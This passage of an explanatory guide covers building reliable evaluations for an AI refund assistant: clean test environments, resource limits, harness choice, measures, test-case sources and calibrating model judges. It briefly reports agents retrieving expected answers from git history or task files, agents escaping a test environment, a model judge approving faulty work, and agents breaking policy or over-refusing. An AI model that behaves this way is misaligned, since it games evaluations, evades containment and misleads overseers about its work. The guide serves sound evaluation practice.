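Because the leak helped some models much more than others, it could change their ranking as well as their scores. The size of the effect also depended on the prompt. When Gupta and colleagues told two Qwen models to inspect the git history, the models scored 17 and 21 points higher than in the cleaned containers. The shop could run into the same problem if it added "check the notes on the order first" to the assistant's prompt and some test orders had notes left by the employee who wrote the tasks. The score would rise because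 of those notes, but the shop would attribute the gain to the new prompt.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) calls looking through the project's history a perfectly reasonable strategy and notes that a developer with the same task would do it too. The fault is in the test environment, and the remedy there was to give the agent a copy of the project with a single entry in its history. Resetting the environment between trials would not have helped, because every fresh copy would contain the answer again. A team therefore has to check what is in the starting state as well as restore it.

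The grader should also be out of the agent's reach. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a robotics benchmark, the grading code runs in a separate container that the agent never sees. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of agents that operate a computer, uses one sandbox (a closed-off environment) for the agent and another for the desktop it works on. It also keeps setup and grading independent of the agent. The refund assistant has less freedom than these agents, but if the task files are in a folder it can search, it may retrieve the expected answer along with the refund policy.

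For the shop, a clean start means a new database, an empty approval queue, no cached documents and no stored memory of the customer. Rebuilding the shop's containers won't clear the payment provider's test account, which runs on the provider's computers, so the harness should create a new test customer for each trial. Isolation must also protect people and systems outside the test, since AI agents got out of a test environment in July 2026. The refund assistant must have no route to live payments and no way to email real customers.

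### How far computing resources move scores

The machine that runs the test can affect the score, even when the test starts clean and uses the right version of the feature. The effect is largest for coding agents, which install software and run programs while they work.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on how computing resources affect a benchmark score. Each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task comes with a recommended amount of processing power and memory. Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource limits, from exactly the recommended amount to no limit, and kept everything else the same, including the Claude model and agent harness. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit.

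Raising resources from the recommended amount to three times as much made the test more reliable. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change by more than chance would explain (p = 0.40), because most of the trials that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Beyond three times, the extra resources made the test easier, because the agent could use methods that had not fit within the earlier limits, such as installing large software packages. The success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points, while errors fell by only 1.6.

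Time limits can matter even more. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, their repaired benchmark, had run out of time. They then allowed up to 32 times the standard limit.

| Benchmark | What changed | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Anthropic) | Recommended resources to no limit | Up 6 points |
| SWE-bench, 227 problems (Anthropic) | Memory raised to five times the baseline | Up 1.54 points |
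| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Gupta and colleagues) | Memory and agent time limits removed | Up roughly 5 to 10 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Buchanan and colleagues) | Time limit raised to 32 times the standard | A 20-point gap between two agent harnesses running GPT-5.4 closed; a 30-point gap with GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 |

The gaps between the agent harnesses in the last row mostly reflected differences in speed rather than ability. Whether speed should count depends on the product. A customer waiting in a chat window cares about it, while someone who leaves an agent to work overnight may not.

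The range in the third row doesn't show how the effect varies by model. In Gupta and colleagues' detailed results, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 9.2 points without the limits, while the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4.0 gained 0.7. Stronger models probably benefit more because more of their failures are tasks they could have finished without the limits. A test under tight limits may therefore understate the benefit of upgrading to a stronger model.

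Anthropic recommends giving each task's container a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the system stops it. If the two values are the same, a brief spike in memory use can end a trial. The gap should be small enough that scores at the two values differ only by noise. Where a limit is too tight, Buchanan and colleagues instead allow at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader need. Their rule is easier for a small team because it doesn't require repeated runs of the whole suite, but it guarantees only that the task is feasible. Anthropic also advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points on public leaderboards unless the runs are known to have used the same resources.

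A refund assistant compiles nothing and needs little memory, so we can learn little about it from the 6-point figure. The smaller effect on SWE-bench, whose tasks use fewer resources, suggests the same. Delays are more likely to affect the assistant's trials. Gupta and colleagues observed that slow responses and retries from the model's servers use up a trial's time, and that trials running on one machine share its network connection. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day but did not measure the effect.

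The 60-second limit in the lamp task should therefore match the time the shop's chat window allows. If the assistant needs 90 seconds under normal conditions, the timeout is a real failure, however good the reply would have been. If it needs 90 seconds only because the harness is running 50 trials at once, the harness caused the failure. The team can tell these cases apart by rerunning a sample of the timeouts one at a time.

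### What users report going wrong

Zhao and colleagues also studied what goes wrong in harnesses themselves. They collected 19,638 GitHub issues, which are bug reports, feature requests and questions that users post on a project's page. Two of them labeled 377 issues by hand. The team then built a classifier on Claude Haiku 4.5 that agreed closely with those labels, and used it to label the rest. Of the total, 16,560 issues were about running evaluations.

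The specification stage accounts for 41.4% of these issues. Many of them come from things the harness doesn't control. Issues with connecting to remote models, such as failed logins, changed addresses and rate limits, make up 48.5% of the issues about preparing a model. Issues with loading stored test data make up 76.4% of those about preparing inputs.

The most common causes of issues are missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on inputs, outputs or program state (17.2%). Scoring errors, where the code runs normally but computes a wrong result, account for 8.3%, or about 1,370 issues. Zhao and colleagues conclude that most of the engineering burden is in getting evaluations to run rather than in computing the metrics.

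That is a fair conclusion about effort, but it doesn't show that scoring errors are a minor risk. The study doesn't weigh issues by severity, so a request for a better help page counts as much as a bug that corrupts a whole benchmark. A failed login is also easy to notice, while a scoring error can produce a believable number. In one case, a metric meant to measure how well two regions of an image overlap computed something else, and nobody noticed until a user checked it against another implementation. In another, the code for a bias test assumed that certain answers were always in the same positions, so it misclassified more than 8,000 answers when someone ran it on data arranged differently. The 8.3% includes only the errors that somebody noticed and reported.

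Issue reports have other gaps. A user who can't install a harness won't reach its scoring bugs, so the early stages may look worse than the later ones. Popular projects attract more reports, and the study included only projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The study assigned each issue one stage and one cause, even if it involved several. It also mixed old problems with current ones. Finally, it left out the private harnesses that companies build for their own products, and the shop would probably end up with one of those.

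The shop can test its scoring code for silent errors. Someone takes a saved trial that passed, adds an unapproved $140 refund to the outcome and runs the graders again. If the trial still passes, the graders are broken. Zhao and colleagues recommend such checks and also suggest comparing two independent versions of the same metric.

### Harbor, Inspect and Promptfoo

The shop doesn't have to write the main loop itself. Three current open-source harnesses differ mainly in what they ask a team to write.

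Harbor, from the team behind Terminal-Bench, requires a folder for each task. The folder holds the instruction, a settings file with resource limits, a container definition, a reference solution and the tests (*Act As a Real Researcher*, 2026). For each trial, Harbor creates a sandbox, runs the agent, runs the checks and writes out the scores and logs (*COMPOSITE-Stem*, 2026). Each task therefore defines its own starting state, and each trial normally starts from a clean copy of it.

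To use Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed with Meridian Labs, a team writes a Python program with three parts: a dataset, a solver that produces the answers and a scorer that grades them. The solver can be a single call to a model or an entire agent, and the program can turn on a sandbox if the test needs one. This gives a team more freedom than a fixed folder does, but also more ways to make mistakes. For example, one of the built-in scorers uses the model under test to grade its own answers unless the team names another model.

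Promptfoo requires a configuration file that lists the prompts, models, test cases and checks. OpenAI's guide to the tool (2026) explains that a team can keep the file beside the application's code and run it from the command line or automatically with each code change. Of the three, Promptfoo requires the least programming for a test that sends text and checks the reply. Testing an agent with its own tools requires additional setup.

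| | Harbor | Inspect | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A test is** | A folder with its own container | A Python program | Entries in a configuration file |
| **Best fit at the shop** | Refunds that change the database | Simulated customers and unusual scoring | Wording and policy answers |
| **Work left to the shop** | Packaging the assistant and test database to run in containers | Writing the solver and turning on the sandbox | Connecting the assistant and resetting the database |

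The lamp task depends on the state of a database, so it favors Harbor, or Inspect with a sandbox. Promptfoo would be quicker to start with for the many tasks that only involve answering questions about the policy. *READY or Not* (2026) notes that an adapter lets Inspect run tasks in Harbor's format, so the choice need not be final. Anthropic suggests picking a framework quickly and spending the effort on the tasks and graders.

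A team should keep its tasks, graders and saved trials in files it controls. OpenAI offered a hosted alternative, Evals, in which teams managed their tests through its website, but scheduled it to become read-only on October 31, 2026 and to shut down on November 30. According to OpenAI's migration guide, users recreate their tests by hand in Promptfoo, and scores based on text similarity may differ there. A team that switches harnesses should therefore run both on the same version of the feature before comparing new scores with old ones.

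## What should be measured, and where do the test cases come from?

To turn a requirement into a measure, a team has to name the quality it cares about, choose an observable sign of it, decide which inputs the result will cover, and set the level that counts as good. A poor choice at any of these steps can still produce a believable percentage. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks in a similar way, with a task that stands in for some phenomenon, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon that the score supports.

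### From a requirement to a measure

The shop could measure its three requirements like this:

| | Refund limit | Policy statements | Clear and fair replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quality** | Staff control over large refunds | Accuracy about the shop's policy | Customers understand the decision and accept how the shop reached it |
| **Observable sign** | Refunds above $100 on an order with no earlier approval | Statements about policy with no matching passage in the policy document | Customers can give the reason for the decision in their own words and rate it as fair |
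| **Inputs** | Requests above $100, including split requests and customers who press for an exception | A random sample of messages from the past three months | Customers who received a decision, with refusals counted separately |
| **Level** | No violations in 600 trials | At least 99% of replies pass | At least as good as replies from the shop's staff |

For the refund limit, the choice of inputs matters most. If only 3% of customers ask for more than $100, a random sample of 600 messages will contain about 18 that could break the limit. The team should therefore write tasks that deliberately test it. The sign must also include the order of events, because an approval filed after the payment doesn't count. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "rule cards" to record such details. Each card gives the source of a rule, when it applies, what the agent must do, what evidence this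 leaves in the transcript and how to judge that evidence.

For policy statements, the level is the hardest choice. OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design* recommends weighing test results against business measures and money. Suppose each reply with an unsupported statement costs the shop $15 in staff time and goodwill. At 20,000 replies a month, the 99% level permits 200 such replies, which cost $3,000. Halving them would save $1,500 a month. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* gives sample targets for a feature that answers questions about documents, including positive ratings for at least 70% of answers. These targets aren't based on anyone's needs, so a shop shouldn't copy them.

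Clarity and fairness have no natural target, but the shop can set one by measuring how well its own staff do. If 88% of customers refused by an employee can explain why they were refused, the assistant should do at least as well. The rubric from earlier is an easier indicator to check, and the harness can apply it on every run, but it doesn't replace the customer interviews.

### Families of measure

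Most measures for AI features belong to one of six families.

| Family | What it counts | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Trials that end in the right outcome | The feature takes actions |
| Support in source documents | Statements that the supplied documents back up | Users can't easily check the facts |
| Compliance with policy | Trials that break no rule | Rules protect money, privacy or legal rights |
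| Harm and refusal | Harmful requests the feature fulfills, and harmless ones it refuses | Anyone can type anything |
| Consistency under rewording | Reworded requests that get the same decision | Users are entitled to equal treatment |
| Latency and cost | Seconds and money per conversation | Users are waiting, or volume is high |

A good result in one family of measures is weak evidence about the others. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models on τ-bench, Sierra's original customer-service benchmark. On the retail tasks, Mistral Large 3 succeeded more often than Kimi K2 Thinking (68% against 61%). But Mistral accurately reported the data it had looked up in only 59% of runs, against 91% for Kimi, according to a model judge. GPT-5 succeeded most often, at 79%, but took about two minutes per task, while the others took about 30 seconds. A team that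 measured only task success would have preferred Mistral to Kimi, and might have chosen GPT-5 without noticing the wait.

Support in source documents is often called groundedness. Microsoft gives the example of a law firm's assistant that cites statutes and could cause serious harm by drawing on the wrong documents. A high groundedness score is little help if the documents themselves are wrong, as with the shop's out-of-date policy document. Microsoft also warns that a well-grounded model can be biased, and advises combining several metrics.

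An evaluation needs separate rates for harmful requests fulfilled and harmless requests refused, because an assistant that refuses everything will never fulfill a harmful request. At the shop, a harmful request might be an order to skip approval from someone who claims to be a manager. A similar but harmless request might be a real customer asking to speak to a manager.

Latency and cost are easy to collect because the harness can record them in the same trials. A team should look at the slowest replies as well as the average, because one customer in twenty could be waiting a minute even when the average is eight seconds.

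Evaluation software often comes with ready-made scores for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by two teachers of a course on the subject, warns that good scores on these qualities don't show that a product works. A refund assistant, for example, can be coherent while explaining the wrong policy. The guide recommends using the scores only to find conversations worth reading.

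### Outcomes and paths

A test can grade what an agent achieved or the steps it took. Anthropic usually favors grading the outcome, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not expect. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) provides some evidence for this from a simulated refund desk. A rule that required tool calls in a set order caught all 50 planted faults in which the agent never read the policy, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs that passed the desk's other rules.

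Grading the outcome requires checking more than the reply. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in business software, recorded 650 runs across 16 systems in which the reply passed its check but the run failed the full evaluation. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) lists wrong end states that a shop could check for in its database when testing retail returns: a refund on the wrong order or item, a refund the customer wasn't eligible for, a duplicate support ticket, a wrong ticket status and a missing compensation record.

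Some requirements, however, concern the path the agent takes. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a bank that wants written confirmation of a disputed payment must tell the customer so and say where to send it. An agent that files the dispute correctly but never tells the customer this leaves the same database record as one that does. Across seven models and 120 tasks in regulated customer service, 69.3% of runs reached the right outcome, but only 13.8% also followed the required process. The second figure reflects a strict standard, under which a single failed finding of any severity fails the run. Cao and colleagues also found that agents had broken a policy, misinformed the customer or committed a similar fault in 27% to 78% of successful runs, depending on the model and type of task.

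The gap can be much smaller. *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents that handle digital tokens, found that grading the final state wrongly accepted only 63 of 3,195 recorded runs. The size of the gap probably depends on whether violations show up in the final state, as a forbidden token transfer does and a missing disclosure does not. Even in *NFTBench*, final-state grading missed every planted case in which the agent gave a forbidden approval and later revoked it.

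The shop should therefore grade outcomes by default and add a path check for each step that is itself a requirement. One check should confirm that approval came before payment, and another that the assistant verified the customer's identity before revealing an order. The shop doesn't need to check whether the assistant read the policy before or after looking up the order.

### Results by slice

A slice is a group of tasks that share a feature, such as the customer's language, the type of customer or the type of request. Averages can hide a serious failure in a small slice. If 5% of the shop's customers write in Spanish and the pass rate for their messages falls from 97% to 77%, the overall rate will fall by only one point.

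Four strong models tested in *CRM-Agent-Bench* had similar strengths and weaknesses. Each had its lowest success rate in customer support, between 61.6% and 65.6%, while rates on retail tasks ranged from 82.1% to 91.6%. An average over all nine domains would have badly misled a company choosing a model for customer support.

OpenAI lists several kinds of input that could each be a slice: languages other than English, misspelled messages, messages with several questions, long conversations and very short requests such as "returns". The shop might also separate guests from account holders, and refusals from approvals. It should choose the slices before it sees the results, because among 30 small slices a few will look bad by chance. The marketing slice in *CRM-Agent-Bench* has only 21 tasks, so each task moves the slice's score by almost five points.

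Translating English test messages may not be enough to cover another language, since *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) questions whether translated benchmarks lead to the same conclusions as ones written in that language. hamel.dev recommends a reviewer who knows both the language and the culture, because a literal translation won't show whether a refusal sounds rude.

### Where cases come from

Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A suite this small is useful early on because changes to a new feature tend to have large effects. The developers' own manual checks are a good first source, followed by the bug tracker and the support queue. A team without users can study an early version instead. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) suggests reviewing 50 to 100 outputs from such a version and sorting the errors by type.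 hamel.dev adds that a person should read at least 30 conversations before asking a model to suggest failures, because the model's suggestions can influence what the person notices.

A suite of past failures can show whether the team has fixed them, but it can't estimate how often customers have problems. If the assistant passes 24 of 30 such tasks, its success rate with real customers could easily be 98%. The shop needs a separate random sample of messages for that estimate. Every source of cases has its own bias:

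| Source | What it adds | Its bias |
|---|---|---|
| Manual checks | Behavior the team already cares about | Developers phrase requests the way they expect customers to |
| Bug reports and complaints | Real failures with real consequences | Many users never report a problem, and those who do tend to report severe ones |
| Logs of real use | Actual wording and proportions | They cover only current customers, and a small sample misses rare cases |
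| Experts | Correct answers to difficult or costly cases | Experts may write neater messages than customers do |
| Synthetic generation | Rare combinations in large numbers | Models write generic messages and may misrepresent some groups of users |

Drawing test cases from several sources helps because the sources have different biases. NVIDIA's *Design a customer evaluation* warns that the test sets companies supply often have unrealistic proportions and inaccurate labels. It also says that if users' prompts are awkward or inconsistent, the test prompts should be too. An employee who tidies up a customer's message before adding it to the suite may remove whatever made the assistant fail.

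Synthetic cases are better when they follow a plan. hamel.dev recommends choosing a few dimensions along which requests vary and writing about 20 combinations by hand. A model then generates more combinations, and a separate prompt turns each into a message. The shop might combine "engraved gift", "angry" and "second complaint" to get "I already told you the name is spelled wrong. Why is this still not sorted?" Such messages can reveal a failure, but not how common it is.

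hamel.dev generally disagrees with Anthropic's advice to build evaluations before the feature can pass them, because teams can't predict how a model will fail. It makes an exception for specific constraints where success is already clear. The shop can follow both: it should write the refund-limit tasks before building anything, and wait to write detailed tests of clarity until someone has read real replies.

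### Agreement and balance

Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. Suppose a shop's AI assistant must decide whether to refund a customer for a mug with a faint scratch, and the policy covers "damaged" goods. If one manager would approve the refund and another wouldn't, the assistant's score on the task will depend on which manager wrote the answer. The shop should clarify the policy or remove the task from the score. But it should keep a list of removed tasks, because customers will keep making such requests and a suite with only easy cases will overstate the assistant's performance.

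The instructions must also mention everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, even though the tests looked for it in one particular place.

A suite also needs both cases where a behavior should occur and cases where it shouldn't. Anthropic learned this when it built tests for web search in its Claude app. Testing only questions that need a search could have led to a model that searched for almost everything. The team therefore included questions that need a search, such as what the weather is, and questions the model can answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of revisions to the prompts and the tests.

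Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case of imbalance in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some tasks asked for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the empty-response agent passed them by changing nothing.

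If the test suite contains only ineligible requests, an assistant that refuses every refund could score as well as one that judges each request correctly. The shop should include about as many requests that deserve a refund as requests that don't, and report the pass rate for each kind separately. To estimate live performance, it should weight each pass rate by that kind's share of real requests.

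### How GitHub tested a model for secret scanning

GitHub had to make most of these choices when it tested a language model meant to reduce false alerts in secret scanning, as it explains in *How to evaluate LLMs before production* (August 2026). Secret scanning searches code for passwords, keys and other credentials that developers have included by mistake. It can also flag strings that only look like credentials, and developers waste time investigating them.

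The team began by asking whether the system could remove false alerts and still catch enough real credentials to be safe. Answering this required measuring precision, the share of alerts that are real, and recall, the share of real credentials that produce an alert. The team aimed to reduce false alerts and raise precision. Because a missed credential can do more harm than an unnecessary alert, it treated recall as a safety constraint that could fall only within a preset range. Latency, cost, reliability and compatibility with the production system also had to stay within limits. Among the versions that met every limit, the team chose the one that removed the most false alerts.

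Recall needs its own limit because a filter can raise precision while discarding real credentials. Suppose 200 of 1,000 alerts are real credentials, so precision is 20%. A filter removes 95% of the 800 false alerts, leaving 40, but also removes 4 of the real credentials. Precision rises to 83% (196 of 236), and recall relative to the original alerts falls to 98%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an attacker could do with the four missed credentials, which precision doesn't measure.

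GitHub had plenty of production data, but the labels were sometimes misleading. A developer might close an alert because it was false, or because they had replaced the credential, accepted the risk or needed to unblock other work. The team recommends manual review of important and ambiguous groups of cases. The shop has the same problem with tickets marked "resolved", since some of those customers will have given up.

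The team also kept the test inputs as messy as real code. When several suspicious strings appeared close together, the model sometimes gave a plausible explanation of the wrong one. A cleaner dataset with one string per example would have hidden this fault. Synthetic cases filled gaps such as placeholders, test code and missing context. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* reports that, for an earlier password-detection tool, developers had GPT-4 write test cases based on what they had learned from existing alerts.

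After each run, the team sorted a sample of the errors by likely source: the model, the prompt, the input, the surrounding system, the dataset or the label. It changed one major thing at a time so it could tell whether a new prompt or a new model had caused an improvement. The final version produced 95% fewer false positives on the test dataset and kept recall within the limit.

That is a large improvement, but GitHub doesn't publish the size of the dataset or the recall limit, so outsiders can't tell how many real credentials the system would miss. The team had also used test results to guide repeated changes, so part of the gain may be specific to the test examples. GitHub treated the result as enough evidence to begin an online experiment, and says it did not prove how the system would behave in every production scenario.

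### How valid are existing tests?

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area:

- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3% took their tasks only from data that was easy to obtain.
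- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

Easily obtained data can distort a test in ways that are hard to notice. Exams that ban calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them won't predict how it handles larger numbers. A shop that reused its staff training exercises as test cases could have a similar problem if the customers in them are all polite and give complete order details. Required output formats can also distort scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks asked for structured output such as JSON, so a model could lose points for formatting when the test was about something else.

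The papers for the other 46.6% of benchmarks gave no evidence either way about validity, so the review doesn't show that those benchmarks are invalid. The review also left out the private suites that companies write for their own products. Those suites benefit from a narrower purpose, but outsiders rarely review them.

Studies that examined the tests directly also found many faults. Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular agent benchmarks for two properties. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity means that a passing grade indicates the agent succeeded at the task. Seven of the ten had problems with task validity, and seven had problems with outcome validity.

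*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. It judged 23 of those verdicts (15.3%) wrong, 16 because the grader had rejected a valid result and 7 because the task was broken. None of the wrong verdicts came from the 24 runs graded against database records. That supports checking refunds in the database, though 24 runs are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%. The study looked only at recorded failures, so it can't show how many recorded passes were wrong.

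Checking whether scores predict what happens in real use is a stronger test than reviewing verdicts. *Gold vs. Translation* cites a 2025 study in which high scores on medical exams did not predict how well models performed on real clinical records. The shop can run a similar check by grading 500 past conversations with its harness and looking up which customers wrote again about the same problem within two weeks. If customers whose conversations passed wrote again as often as those whose conversations failed, the score isn't measuring whether the assistant solved their problems.

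## How are outputs graded, and who checks the grader?

A pass rate is a count of graders' verdicts, so it can be no more accurate than the graders. Suppose the refund assistant's pass rate rises from 80% to 85% after someone edits its prompt. The replies may have improved, or they may now contain mistakes that the grader tends to miss. The shop can only find out by testing the grader too.

### Code, model judges and people

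A code grader applies a fixed rule to a transcript or an outcome. It might compare a reply with a stored text, check which tools the assistant called or look for a refund in the database. It is fast and cheap to run, it gives the same result every time, and a developer can see why a trial failed, so it is the right grader for the $100 limit. However, whoever writes the rule has to anticipate every valid answer. For example, a grader that looks for "refund approved" will fail a reply that says "your money is on its way".

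A model judge receives the criteria and the material to grade, and returns a verdict. It can grade one reply against a rubric, compare a reply with a reference answer or choose the better of two replies. It can handle replies that are worded freely, but it costs more than grading with code and may give different verdicts on the same reply. It can also give a convincing reason for a wrong verdict. An engineer at Anthropic who built a judge to test web applications found that early versions identified real faults, argued that the faults didn't matter much and approved the work anyway.

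Human graders set the standard for the other two kinds of grader, provided they know the policy and the customers. They are slow and expensive, they disagree with each other, and their criteria can change as they grade. What the labeling software shows them can also influence their grades. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study that used people to check a model judge, acknowledges that its labeling form displayed the judge's verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it.

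Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, with model judges where necessary or where a team needs more flexibility, and sparingly with people as an additional check. Following this advice, the shop would use code to check the refund limit and a model judge to check policy statements. A model judge can also apply the rubric for clarity and fairness on every run, while employees check a sample of its verdicts.

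The harness also needs a rule for combining graders' scores. It can require every grader to pass the trial, or require the weighted total to reach a threshold. A weighted total would be a poor choice for the refund limit. If three graders count equally and two passes are enough, an assistant can pay out $140 without approval and still pass by writing a polite and accurate reply. Partial credit is more useful for tracking progress. In Anthropic's example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

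### A rubric for refusals

The shop's rubric for clear replies needs more detail before a model can apply it consistently. The instructions for a judge that grades refusals might look like this:

```text
Quality: the reply explains the refusal.
Material: the customer's message, the order record, the full reply.

Grade only the explanation. Ignore tone, length and whether
the refusal was correct. Other graders check those.

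When a shop refuses a refund, the reply to the customer passes if its first two sentences state the refusal, it gives the reason that applies to this order, and it says how to appeal. "You returned it after 41 days and the limit is 30" is enough of a reason, but "Our policy does not allow this refund" is not.

FAIL if any of these is false.

UNKNOWN if part of the material is missing, or if you cannot
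tell whether the reply is a refusal.

Quote the words that support your answer, then give the verdict.
```

The two sample sentences matter most because, without them, graders could disagree about whether "our policy does not allow this refund" counts as a reason.

Anthropic suggests giving the judge an "unknown" option because it may otherwise invent an answer when it lacks information. The harness should count these verdicts separately. If 150 of 200 replies pass, 30 fail and 20 are unknown, the pass rate is 75% if the harness counts unknowns as failures and 83% if it excludes them. An employee can resolve the difference by grading the 20 unknown replies.

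The rubric covers one quality because Anthropic also advises using a separate judge for each. A single judge that grades explanation, tone and policy support together may credit a warm reply for a reason it never states. Separate judges cost more and may be more biased. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that judges favored their own model's output more when they received criteria one at a time than all at once. The effect was small, so separate judges are still the better default.

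### Calibrating the judge

Calibration means measuring how often the judge agrees with people whose verdicts the team trusts. The shop could do it in four steps:

1. Collect 300 refusals, including some from older versions of the assistant so that there are enough bad ones.
2. Have two employees who handle refunds grade each reply with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and settle any disagreements.
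3. Set 200 of the replies aside. Use the other 100 to improve the judge's instructions, by reading the cases where it disagrees with the employees.
4. Run the finished judge once on the 200 held-out replies and count its errors on good and bad replies separately.

The held-out replies are necessary because a team can keep editing instructions until they fit the first 100 replies, including their quirks. The engineer at Anthropic improved the web-testing judge in much the same way, by reading its logs and changing its prompt wherever its verdicts differed from the engineer's. After several rounds, the judge still missed some bugs.

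Suppose the held-out results are as follows:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **100 good replies** | 95 | 5 |
| **100 bad replies** | 30 | 70 |

The judge passes 95% of good replies (its sensitivity) and fails 70% of bad ones (its specificity), so it is much better at recognizing good replies than at catching bad ones. Its raw agreement with the employees, 165 out of 200 or 82.5%, does not show this difference.

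Raw agreement can be even more misleading when most replies are good. If 95% of replies are good, a judge that passes everything will agree with the employees 95% of the time without ever finding a fault. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept their overall pass rate but gave their verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The judge that passes everything scores 0 because its actual agreement and chance agreement are both 95%. The shop's judge scores 0.65 on the 200 held-out replies, where chance agreement is 50%.

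Kappa is useful for comparing judges on the same material. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.309 for GPT-4o, 0.606 for GPT-5.4 and 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeBench, a collection of difficult comparisons. But kappa depends on the mix of good and bad replies. If the shop's judge kept the same error rates on a set with 95% good replies, its raw agreement would rise to 94% and its kappa would fall to 0.50. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix in this way, so they are the numbers to use for correcting a pass rate.

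### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 new refusals, of which 600 are good. It passes 95% of the good ones, or 570, and 30% of the 400 bad ones, or 120. It therefore reports a pass rate of 69% when the true rate is 60%. The shop doesn't know the true rate, but it can work backwards from the judge's error rates:

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

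Here the formula gives (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.39 / 0.65 = 60%. It comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests for disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

An imperfect judge can also make a product look worse than it is. This judge overstates the pass rate when the true rate is below about 86% and understates it above that. If 99% of refusals were good, the judge would pass only 94%, because it wrongly fails one in twenty of the good ones. A shop that did not correct this number would think the assistant had missed a 99% target it had met.

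The corrected rate is less precise than the raw one appears to be, because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance:

```text
[ p(1-p)/n  +  (1-t)² × sp(1-sp)/b  +  t² × se(1-se)/g ]  /  (se+sp-1)²

p = observed rate      n = replies the judge graded
t = corrected rate
sp = specificity       b = bad replies in the calibration set
se = sensitivity       g = good replies in the calibration set
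```

With 1,000 judged replies and the 200 labels above, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate runs from about 52% to 68%. The interval around the raw 69% is narrower, from 66% to 72%, but it doesn't contain the true rate. Even if the judge graded 10,000 replies, the corrected estimate would still be uncertain by about 7 points in either direction, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

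The employees could instead grade 200 randomly chosen refusals and ignore the judge. That estimate would also be uncertain by about 7 points, so in this example the judge adds no precision. Lee and colleagues found the same problem when they tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two replies. With the same number of human labels, none of the judges could beat human grading alone. GPT-4.1-mini could do so on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The shop may still want the judge because it grades every trial, which helps find individual failures, and because the team may be able to reuse the calibration next week without new labels.

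The correction has several requirements:

- The employees' verdicts must be right, since the formula treats them as the truth.
- Sensitivity and specificity must add up to more than 1, which means the judge does better than guessing.
- The judge must make errors at the same rates on the new replies as on the calibration set.

The two sets don't need the same share of good replies, so the shop can add extra bad replies to the calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to report all this. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The study gives corrected rates with confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in the model's error rates, and states its assumption that those error rates hold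 across all 65,704 pairs.

With too few labels, the formula can give impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labeled examples for estimating specificity on one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero.

### When a judge's errors change between versions

Constant error rates are the hardest requirement to meet, because teams mostly use judges to compare versions of a product. Suppose a new prompt makes the assistant more fluent without improving its explanations. The true pass rate stays at 60%, but the judge now catches only 60% of the bad replies instead of 70%, so it reports a pass rate of 73%. If the shop corrects this with the old calibration, it will get 66% and conclude that the new prompt improved the assistant by 6 points.

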